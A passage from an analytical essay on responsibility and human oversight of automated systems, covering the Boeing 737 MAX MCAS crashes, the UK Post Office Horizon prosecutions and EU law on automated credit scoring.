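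Boeing's safety assessment tests left out much of what a crew would face. To imitate an MCAS failure, Boeing made the simulator's stabiliser move and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate a broken sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no conflicting speed or altitude readings to distract them. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and carries less demanding safety requirements. When it strengthened MCAS in 2016, it had pilots repeat the assessment in a simulator and kept the rating. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights had responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

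The pilots also had less information than Boeing could have given them. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

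A cockpit alert might have compensated for the missing pages. Boeing designed the MAX to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the message did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this. Most MAX crews therefore got no warning of a sensor mismatch, whereas the MD-80's pilots could see a mismatch between the speed card and the weight display.

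The FAA might have caught these problems, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. In 2015 one of them asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activations. Four knew about the test pilot's ten-second response in the simulator. The committee found no evidence that any of this information reached the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result, and the committee accepts that not reporting some of these matters broke no rule.

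In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. So the people with the best grounds to object depended for their jobs on the company whose schedule they would have delayed by objecting. On these points the committee's account rests largely on Boeing's own emails, minutes and survey results, though it has a partisan origin and its language is severe.

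### What Boeing and the FAA answered

Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and were the same for all its models. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee largely accepted this, but argued that the rules need repair if an aircraft model can satisfy them and then crash twice in five months.

An FAA office came close to a similar view in a review, begun in January 2019, of how the agency had certified MCAS. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the office's draft found Boeing had met every requirement, but implied that Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about matters such as reaction time were faulty. FAA managers were still reading the draft when flight 302 crashed, and the agency never finished it.

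By then Boeing and the FAA had agreed that the software needed changing, but had judged that the risk to aircraft in service did not justify anything beyond the November directive. Pilots therefore had to deal with the problem themselves for another four months. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

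Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* quotes a statement in which Boeing promised to act on the Indonesian investigators' recommendations. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said the Indonesian findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch this.

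The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. The main one was that when a design relies on pilots to respond immediately to a failure, the manufacturer should consider every alert the failure would set off, and change the design, procedures or training if pilots might not respond as assumed. The board wanted this to apply to other manufacturers' airliners as well as the MAX. It also asked for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews what to do first when several alarms go off at once.

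The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ too much. It acts once for each rise in the angle of attack, so a pilot's correction no longer makes it act again. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots have to train for the system in a simulator.

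The limit on stabiliser movement probably did the most to return control to the pilots. On flight 302 they had to identify the fault, choose the right procedure and restore the trim before the aircraft was going too fast. With the new software, pilots should be able to hold the aircraft by pulling back, as they would anyway when the nose drops, while they work out what has happened.

### The moral crumple zone

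After the crashes, some critics questioned the pilots' skill and the airlines' standards. The two Lion Air pilots had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had over 5,500 hours on 737s, though he had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207. Daniel Carey, then head of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress it was presumptuous to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the accidents.

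Criticism of the pilots risked making them what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone a human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. That human tends to be the person nearest to the failure, who may have had very little control over the system. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The NTSB compared the MAX accidents with that flight because French investigators had found that its failure messages did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

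The official findings on the MAX departed from Elish's pattern. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, as Flightradar24 noted, and the US and French safety boards publicly objected. The NTSB (2022) published the comments Ethiopia had left out of its final report, and the NTSB (2023) repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

Taking that objection seriously does not require blaming the crew. High engine power and incomplete trim both made flight 302 harder to save, and the pilots could in principle have changed both. An investigation that leaves out these factors cannot explain why two trained pilots, facing so many alarms, did not change them.

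Experiments suggest that merely having an override can shift blame onto the person who holds it. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) summarises a series of online studies from the journal *Cognition*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into another car and badly hurt both drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the others read that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. When the manual mode existed, participants condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. Stories about a surgical robot, an AI system that reads X-rays and an automated investment adviser produced the same shift.

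A further study, with 454 Americans, looked for the reason. A manual mode made participants more likely to think that the human had caused the accident and could have prevented it, and they still blamed the human when they knew that the AI made fewer mistakes than human drivers. Yet most of another 97 Americans, asked to choose a car, wanted the manual mode even when it cost 10 percent more and the autonomous mode drove better. The participants judged short fictional stories in which the human had left the machine in charge, so observers may be more forgiving of pilots who tried to regain control until the crash.

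Overseers seem to judge themselves by how much choice they had. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone ran into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available responses or reject them all. The screen always listed six responses, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last video, every response led to a crash.

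Participants with one available response felt less responsible for the outcome than the rest. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Responsibility ratings for the drone's developer did not change with the number of options. Faas and colleagues describe the ratings for the AI as unchanged too, but their statistics show a difference between one option and six. Participants could always refuse every option but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because refusing could not save the drone.

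Together, the experiments suggest that an operator who can only approve or refuse may feel little responsibility, while outsiders who hear that a manual mode existed hold the operator responsible for not using it. No one has yet tested both reactions to the same accident.

The drone study also raises a problem with keeping a person in charge for the sake of safety. Restricting participants' options improved their decisions only when the AI left them a single option. The participants then contributed almost nothing, and Faas and colleagues question whether rules should require a human overseer in such cases.

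## The Post Office Horizon system: when the supplier holds the records

Unlike the pilots of flight 302, who ran out of time, the people who ran Britain's small post offices had weeks, and sometimes years, to dispute a figure they thought was wrong. Many still lost, because the records that might have proved them right were on computers that another company ran.

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu's British subsidiary ICL built it, and Fujitsu has run it since. Fujitsu was the supplier, the Post Office was the deployer, and the operators were subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran branches under contract. When a branch held less money than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

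### Balancing a branch

Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these entries to work out how much cash and stock a branch should have. At the end of each trading period, which from 2005 lasted four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the result. Suppose a branch began with £30,000 in cash, took in £52,000 and paid out £41,000 in pensions and withdrawals. Horizon would calculate that it should have £41,000. If the subpostmaster counted only £39,000, the screen would show a shortfall of £2,000.

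Horizon showed the same shortfall whether a thief had taken the money, a clerk had handed over too much or mistyped an amount, or the software had recorded a payment that never happened. The subpostmaster could recount the cash and check the branch's printouts, which might expose a typing error. But finding a software fault required data and technical knowledge that only Fujitsu had.

The subpostmaster also had to complete the account before the branch could move on to the next trading period. For a shortfall of more than £150, Horizon offered a choice between paying at once and "settling centrally". Counting the things a subpostmaster could do outside the menu, the possible responses were these:

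| Response | What followed |
|---|---|
| Pay the difference by cash or cheque | The account balanced and Horizon's figure stood |
| Settle centrally | The shortfall left the branch account and became a debt to the Post Office |
| Settle centrally, then telephone the helpline | The Post Office might hold off collecting while it looked into the matter, but Horizon showed no dispute |
| Refuse to complete the account | The branch could not move to the next period, and the subpostmaster risked breaching the contract |
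| Type in a cash count that matched Horizon's figure | The account balanced, and the subpostmaster had falsified it |

Choosing "settle centrally" postponed the payment and made the subpostmaster appear to have accepted the debt, although the name suggests that head office would sort the problem out. Until the Post Office removed the option in 2005, a branch could sometimes hold a disputed sum in a suspense account. After that, a subpostmaster could not record on Horizon that the figure was wrong and still finish the month on the system.

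The outcome therefore depended on the telephone call and how the Post Office responded to it. When Jo Hamilton, who ran the branch in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough, followed the helpline's instructions for dealing with a £2,000 shortfall, the shortfall doubled to £4,000. Another subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, said that the Post Office had promised her MP "a full investigation". In the later court case, *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge concluded that this investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". The Post Office had passed the complaint to the supplier and accepted the supplier's opinion of its own product.

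### What the High Court found about the software

A group of 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on their contracts in March 2019 and on the software on 16 December, in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). He found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". He found the version that replaced it in 2010 somewhat better, but still too faulty to justify the Post Office's confidence in it. He considered the version in use by the time of the trial much more reliable.

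The appendix *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists the Horizon bugs by name, with the years in which branches experienced them. The Dalmellington bug, one of the easiest to follow, is named after a Scottish village whose subpostmaster encountered it in October 2015. She was moving £8,000 in cash to an outreach service, a part-time counter in another community, and had to confirm on Horizon that the money had arrived. The screen did not move on, so she kept pressing Enter, and each press recorded another delivery. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the outreach service, which had received only £8,000, appeared to be £24,000 short.

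The mistake was fairly easy to see here, since four identical deliveries in a row look odd and the sending branch had a record of only one. Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 similar duplicates over the previous five years. Branches or the Post Office had already corrected 108 of them. That is a good rate for an error that leaves a matching record elsewhere, but the bug kept producing false entries for five years while people corrected them one branch at a time. The Dutch complaints procedure had the same weakness, because correcting one applicant's record did not help the next applicant.

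The Post Office's best argument at trial was its expert's calculation that bugs were far too rare to explain the claimants' losses, since Horizon handled millions of transactions a day, nearly all of them correctly. Fraser rejected the analysis. Overall reliability is weak evidence about the cases that reached court. If 12,000 branches each complete 12 accounts a year, that makes 144,000 accounts, and an invented error rate of one in a thousand would still produce 144 wrong accounts a year. Prosecutions averaged about 60 a year between 1999 and 2015. Many errors would be small or in the branch's favour, but the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters whose accounts did not balance, and software errors would be concentrated in that group.

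Green, Donnelly and colleagues, who represented the claimants, concluded from the judgment that a party should put forward a realistic case backed by careful evidence (*High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, 2020). Fraser was blunter, comparing the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat.

### Who could change the accounts

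For years the Post Office maintained that nobody outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. It told the BBC in 2015 that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove a transaction once a branch had recorded it. Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, change or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, testified that staff had made changes of this kind, and the Post Office's side had to correct its witness evidence on the subject.

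Under the original Horizon, each branch kept its data on its own counter computers. Fujitsu's engineers could connect to these computers and add entries, some of which looked as if the branch had made them. After 2010 the data moved to a central database, which some Fujitsu staff had privileges to change directly.

Support engineers sometimes need this kind of remote access to repair damaged data, and the judgment does not show that Fujitsu staff used it to steal or to frame anyone. But the access undermined an inference on which the prosecutions relied, that a shortfall pointed to someone in the branch because only people there could change its accounts. Remote engineers could also make entries, and the subpostmaster could not see which ones they had made, so the accounts were not good evidence of what the subpostmaster had done.

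Staff at both companies understood the problem by 2010. That autumn they met to discuss the bug at the top of Fraser's list, Receipts and Payments Mismatch. If a user cancelled at a particular moment while dealing with a discrepancy, the discrepancy vanished from the branch's figures but stayed in the Post Office's own, so the branch appeared to balance when it did not. The bug had affected about 60 branches. One proposed fix was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into each branch's account. According to the note of the meeting, this could lead to questions about "tampering", and changing a branch's data without telling the branch might have moral implications. The note also included a warning that the bug could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures.

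One such case went to trial that October. The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She argued that Horizon might be at fault, but her expert did not receive all the data he asked for. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and nobody told the defence about the newly discovered bug. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She was trying to show that Horizon could produce false figures without the branch noticing, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had a document describing a case in which it had done so, though that bug may well have had nothing to do with her shortfall.

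### From the records to the verdict

The courts decided whether anyone was guilty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office's control over the records mattered because of the rules about who had to prove what.

Under the older standard contract, subpostmasters had to make good losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", along with losses caused by their assistants. The Post Office treated every shortfall on Horizon as covered by these terms, so subpostmasters had to explain a loss or pay for it. In March 2019 Fraser ruled that the burden of proof was on the Post Office, which had to show that a loss was real and of a kind for which the subpostmaster was liable. He also refused to treat the monthly statement as the subpostmaster's agreement to its figures, because subpostmasters had no way to dispute them in Horizon.

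That ruling came 12 years after Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, lost his own case. He had phoned for help repeatedly as shortfalls built up, and the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He had no lawyer at the trial. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong, and in 2007 ordered him to pay. The Post Office's legal costs came to £321,000, and Castleton went bankrupt.

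Criminal cases should have been harder for the Post Office, because a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, follow up reasonable lines of inquiry and hand over material that might help the defence. But in England and Wales anyone can bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers. It was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same case. It also wanted its money back and had a commercial interest in the public's trust in Horizon, so evidence of a bug would have damaged its business as well as helping the defendant.

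In Hamilton's case, the Post Office's own investigator reported that he had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped the charge when she agreed to plead guilty to false accounting and repay about £36,000. It also did not want her to blame Horizon. She had entered false cash figures, as some subpostmasters did when they could not make up a shortfall and did not want to lose the branch. The shortfall that pushed her to do this may never have existed, but entering false figures was itself a crime, and on paper it made her look as if she were hiding a theft.

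Splitting the roles would not have been enough by itself. In Scotland, an independent public prosecutor also took subpostmasters to court on Horizon evidence, and in England the Crown Prosecution Service brought some of the cases. Those prosecutors had no commercial reason to protect Horizon, but they got their evidence from the Post Office, which got it from Fujitsu.

### The presumption that computers work

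A court rule made it easier to stop there. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the rule's history. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred the use of a computer-produced document to prove a fact unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing this section without a replacement. Parliament did so, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The change came just as the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country.

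The presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes this threshold as low in principle. But the defendant still needs evidence, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says this is unlikely to be available to someone without access to the system. Subpostmasters could deny taking the money, but to show that Horizon had made a mistake, they needed Fujitsu's error logs and its detailed archive of transactions. They had to get extracts from the archive through the Post Office, which had a yearly allowance from Fujitsu and paid for anything beyond it. The Post Office often did not request the data at all.

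The subpostmaster therefore lacked the grounds that a usable override requires. The law allowed them to challenge the figure, and a criminal trial gave them months to do it, but the other side of the case held the material they needed.

Some lawyers think the presumption gets too much of the blame. They argue that if the Post Office had disclosed what it and Fujitsu knew about bugs, defendants could easily have rebutted the presumption, and the law would not have needed to change. This argument has considerable force. Section 69 might not have saved many defendants either, because the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu witness to say that the computer was working properly, more or less as it did under the presumption. But disclosure depends on a prosecutor recognising that a document might help the defence. The presumption gave prosecutors a reason not to look for such documents, including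 Fujitsu's list of known faults, because they did not have to prove that the computer worked.

### Overturning the convictions

About 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to inquiry figures reported in City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Some 236 went to prison.

In July 2013, a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer it had relied on as an expert witness had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence after Clarke's advice, but people it had already convicted did not see the advice until 2020.

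On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that Horizon's data had been essential to those 39 cases and that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose the system's problems. The court ruled that the defendants could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to its conscience. It dismissed the other three appeals because it did not think those cases had depended on Horizon.

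Someone had to bring each appeal, and many former subpostmasters wanted nothing more to do with courts. In May 2024 Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group if they met conditions on date, offence and prosecutor. Scotland passed a similar act. Parliament accepted that this would probably clear a few people who had really stolen. The UK act excluded cases that the Court of Appeal had already considered and rejected, and prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions.

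### The inquiry, the Post Office and Fujitsu

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, heard 298 witnesses and examined close to 2.3 million pages of documents, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the effects on subpostmasters and their families, including the 13 suicides. In early conclusions, Williams also found that Fujitsu employees knew of bugs in the system, that people at the Post Office should have known, and that both nevertheless kept up the fiction that the data was always accurate.

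The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* explains that the rest of the report will address who was at fault. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had no sense of a conspiracy. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), on the journalist's blog Post Office Scandal, said in June that the delayed findings could not appear before September 2026 and probably would not appear then. The inquiry was still sending warning letters, which let people respond to proposed criticism before publication.

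The Post Office now accepts the main criticism. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said in a Post Office statement (2025) that it "did not listen to postmasters" and had let them down. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, he said that over £1.2 billion in compensation had been paid so far to 9,100 people.

Fujitsu has also changed its position. Its staff had given evidence supporting Horizon's figures. But in January 2024 its European head, Paul Patterson, apologised to MPs, said the company had known of bugs from an early stage, and accepted a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* suggest that the contribution is nearly settled and that Fujitsu is still likely to receive more public money.

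Police are investigating people connected with both organisations. By May 2026 they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, and they hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The commander in charge said this could take up to five years longer without more staff. The subpostmasters had been the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures, for over a decade before anyone began to examine the people behind it.

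### Attempts to change the presumption

The government consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025. It was considering new rules for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output, and wanted to exempt material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group. Exempting them is convenient because courts handle many driving cases, but a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor signal, so the line between generating and recording is less clear than the government implied.

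Ministers have mainly worried about delay. In 2024 they objected that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden of proof could hold up prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, quotes this objection in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* and replies that evidence used so widely needs the most scrutiny.

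Amendment 21 to the Victims and Courts Bill, proposed in the House of Lords, was meant to meet the objection. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most computer evidence would still have gone through unchallenged. The prosecution would have had extra work only where the parties really disagreed about the computer, as they did over Horizon.

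Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, left a meeting with the minister believing she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He relayed her account of stricter systems abroad, including France, where a party has to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, where a system must meet formal test protocols. He pointed out that criminal courts in those countries still function. In the same debate, Lord Keen, for the Conservative opposition, complained that the government had already had long enough. The bill became law without the amendment, as the Victims and Courts Act 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026).

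New rules could require a prosecutor to disclose a system's known faults or let a defence expert examine it. Such rules would do more for someone in Misra's position than abolishing the presumption alone, because they would deal with access to the records. Kidron asked the minister how a person could argue that a system had gone wrong without proper access to it. Arbuthnot wanted the same changes in the Civil Procedure Rules. New criminal rules would not have applied to Castleton, who lost his case in a civil court.

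The Post Office is still defending Capture, accounting software that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. The 2024 Act does not cover convictions based on it. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, in which the convicted subpostmaster had died and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. He said that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office told him it held no information about Capture.

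## Credit scoring in the EU: when the law treats the score as the decision

The Post Office relied on figures that only Fujitsu could check. A German bank that looks up a customer's credit score is in a similar position, because the credit agency holds the data and the formula. If the bank refuses a loan, the customer may get no explanation from either company. The bank does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency maintains that it made no decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds courts in every member state, ruled that producing a score can itself be the decision.

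### A refused loan in Germany

The agency in the case, SCHUFA, is a private company that sells information on consumers' creditworthiness to banks and other businesses. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the others did. SCHUFA is the supplier, the bank is the deployer, and the employee who handles the application, if there is one, is the operator.

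In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender turned down a customer, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors in the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

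OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court suspected that the score normally determined whether a lender would deal with someone, and in October 2021 it asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could count as an automated decision.

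### What Article 22 forbids

The question depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

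The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the result and have a human look at the case. Other articles of the GDPR entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

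Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that places an employee between the software and the customer can argue that it no longer applies. This gives companies a reason to add an employee even if that employee does nothing useful. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

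### Why the court counted the score

SCHUFA's software calculated the score without human help, so the CJEU easily found that the word "solely" applied. The word "decision", which the GDPR does not define, was harder to interpret. According to one of the regulation's explanatory recitals, a decision may include "a measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover a calculated probability.

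A SCHUFA score affects consumers only when lenders act on it, so the CJEU considered how lenders used it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with insufficient scores. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic of an automated decision, because it would not have made one. The lender might owe her that information but generally would not have it. The court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use the three-way arrangement to get around Article 22. The lender could widen the gap by having an employee sign the refusal and then arguing that its own decision was not automated either.

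Under the ruling, SCHUFA can no longer rely on the employee's signature if the employee nearly always follows a low score. The decision can then legally count as already made when the score arrives. The court looked for the step that determined the outcome, as an analyst looking for a control point would, and gave little weight to which company claimed to decide.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

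The CJEU did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that the ruling makes the score's legal status depend on a factual finding about how lenders use it. That finding is only a measure of how often lenders' decisions match the score, so it does not show how much the score influences them.

Suppose a bank receives 200 applications from people with low scores and refuses 190 of them. If its staff would have refused 150 of those anyway because of low incomes or existing debts, the score changed 40 outcomes, but if they would have refused only 20, it changed 170. The refusal rate is 95 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the score influenced the decisions. Researchers can measure that influence by showing a score to some decision-makers and hiding it from others, as they have done with judges, but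 the GDPR does not require lenders to run such a test.

Another problem for SCHUFA is that it calculates the score before the lender uses it. One bank might refuse nearly everyone below a certain score, while another treats the same score as one of ten factors. Under the CJEU's reasoning, SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it supplies the first bank but may not when it supplies the second, even though the calculation is identical. SCHUFA could ask the banks how they use its scores, but they may prefer to keep their lending criteria private, and a bank that wants to keep buying scores has a reason to play down how much it depends on them.

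SCHUFA responded to the ruling by saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually the only factor in whether they signed a contract. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how much the score determines the outcome, because a bank can look at an applicant's income, job and debts and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

If the score is a decision, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the borrower, so it would have to argue that the score is necessary for the borrower's contract with the bank, obtain explicit consent, or rely on a national law. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law, because that law regulated how lenders use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that court to decide whether Germany had a valid exception, as the National Law Review notes. In February 2024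 the German cabinet approved a bill to give scoring a new legal basis, with limits on the data that agencies could use, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early.

Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that the agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. This complicates the right to human intervention. A SCHUFA employee can correct an old entry and recalculate the score, but only a bank employee can grant the loan, and the bank employee cannot see the entry. OQ might have needed both of them to act, and the law gives neither any power over the other's part of the decision.

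### The customer with a good score

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), the CJEU decided how much a credit agency must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she could not have learned from the score alone why she was refused.

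The CJEU held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's personal data, as quoted by the blog datenschutz notizen, and that the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because few customers could use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency could tell her that she would have passed if its records had not contained one unpaid bill. If she had paid that bill, she would then know what to dispute.

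According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. It gives the customer the grounds needed to use an override, help that the applicant in the Dutch welfare example did not have.

An agency can still object that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. But CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that secrecy does not prevent the agency from giving the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the agency's. The "must not" in the title means only "need not". Such a review would have mattered in a case like Seema Misra's, where the defence could not get all the Horizon data it wanted.

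The explanation covers only how the score was calculated. A customer could learn exactly how an unpaid bill lowered her score and still not know how the phone company used the score, or whether an employee looked at it. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score that adds up points for twelve published criteria, so consumers can check the arithmetic themselves, but they still cannot check the cut-off a bank applies.

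### How much must the human do?

No human took part in calculating OQ's score, so the CJEU did not have to say how much a human reviewer must contribute. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that specialist staff investigated before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

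The appeal court concluded that the involvement of Uber's staff was not much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and they had not spoken to the drivers before deciding. Uber maintained that its staff carried out meaningful reviews. A related case in the lower court was simpler because no employee was involved. Software at Ola, another ride-hailing company, deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid.

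The Amsterdam court examined the reviewers and what they did, whereas the CJEU examined how often lenders followed the score. A company could pass the first test and fail the second if its well-trained reviewers interviewed every driver but still agreed with the software 99 times in 100. Asking about the reviewers' work helps show whether they are deferring to the software, but a company can train its staff to produce convincing paperwork.

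The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Credit scoring is profiling, so a lender that relied heavily on a score would have trouble showing that a signature was meaningful involvement. But ministers can make regulations stating that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count, so a government could settle whether a disputed practice counts without waiting for a court.

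The UK act also relaxed the rules for decisions made by software alone. Companies may now make significant decisions this way in most circumstances, if they tell the person, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Human review has largely moved from before the decision to after it, and happens only if the customer asks.

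### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires human oversight whether or not a human makes the final decision. Article 14 mainly concerns the supplier, which the act calls the provider and which must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

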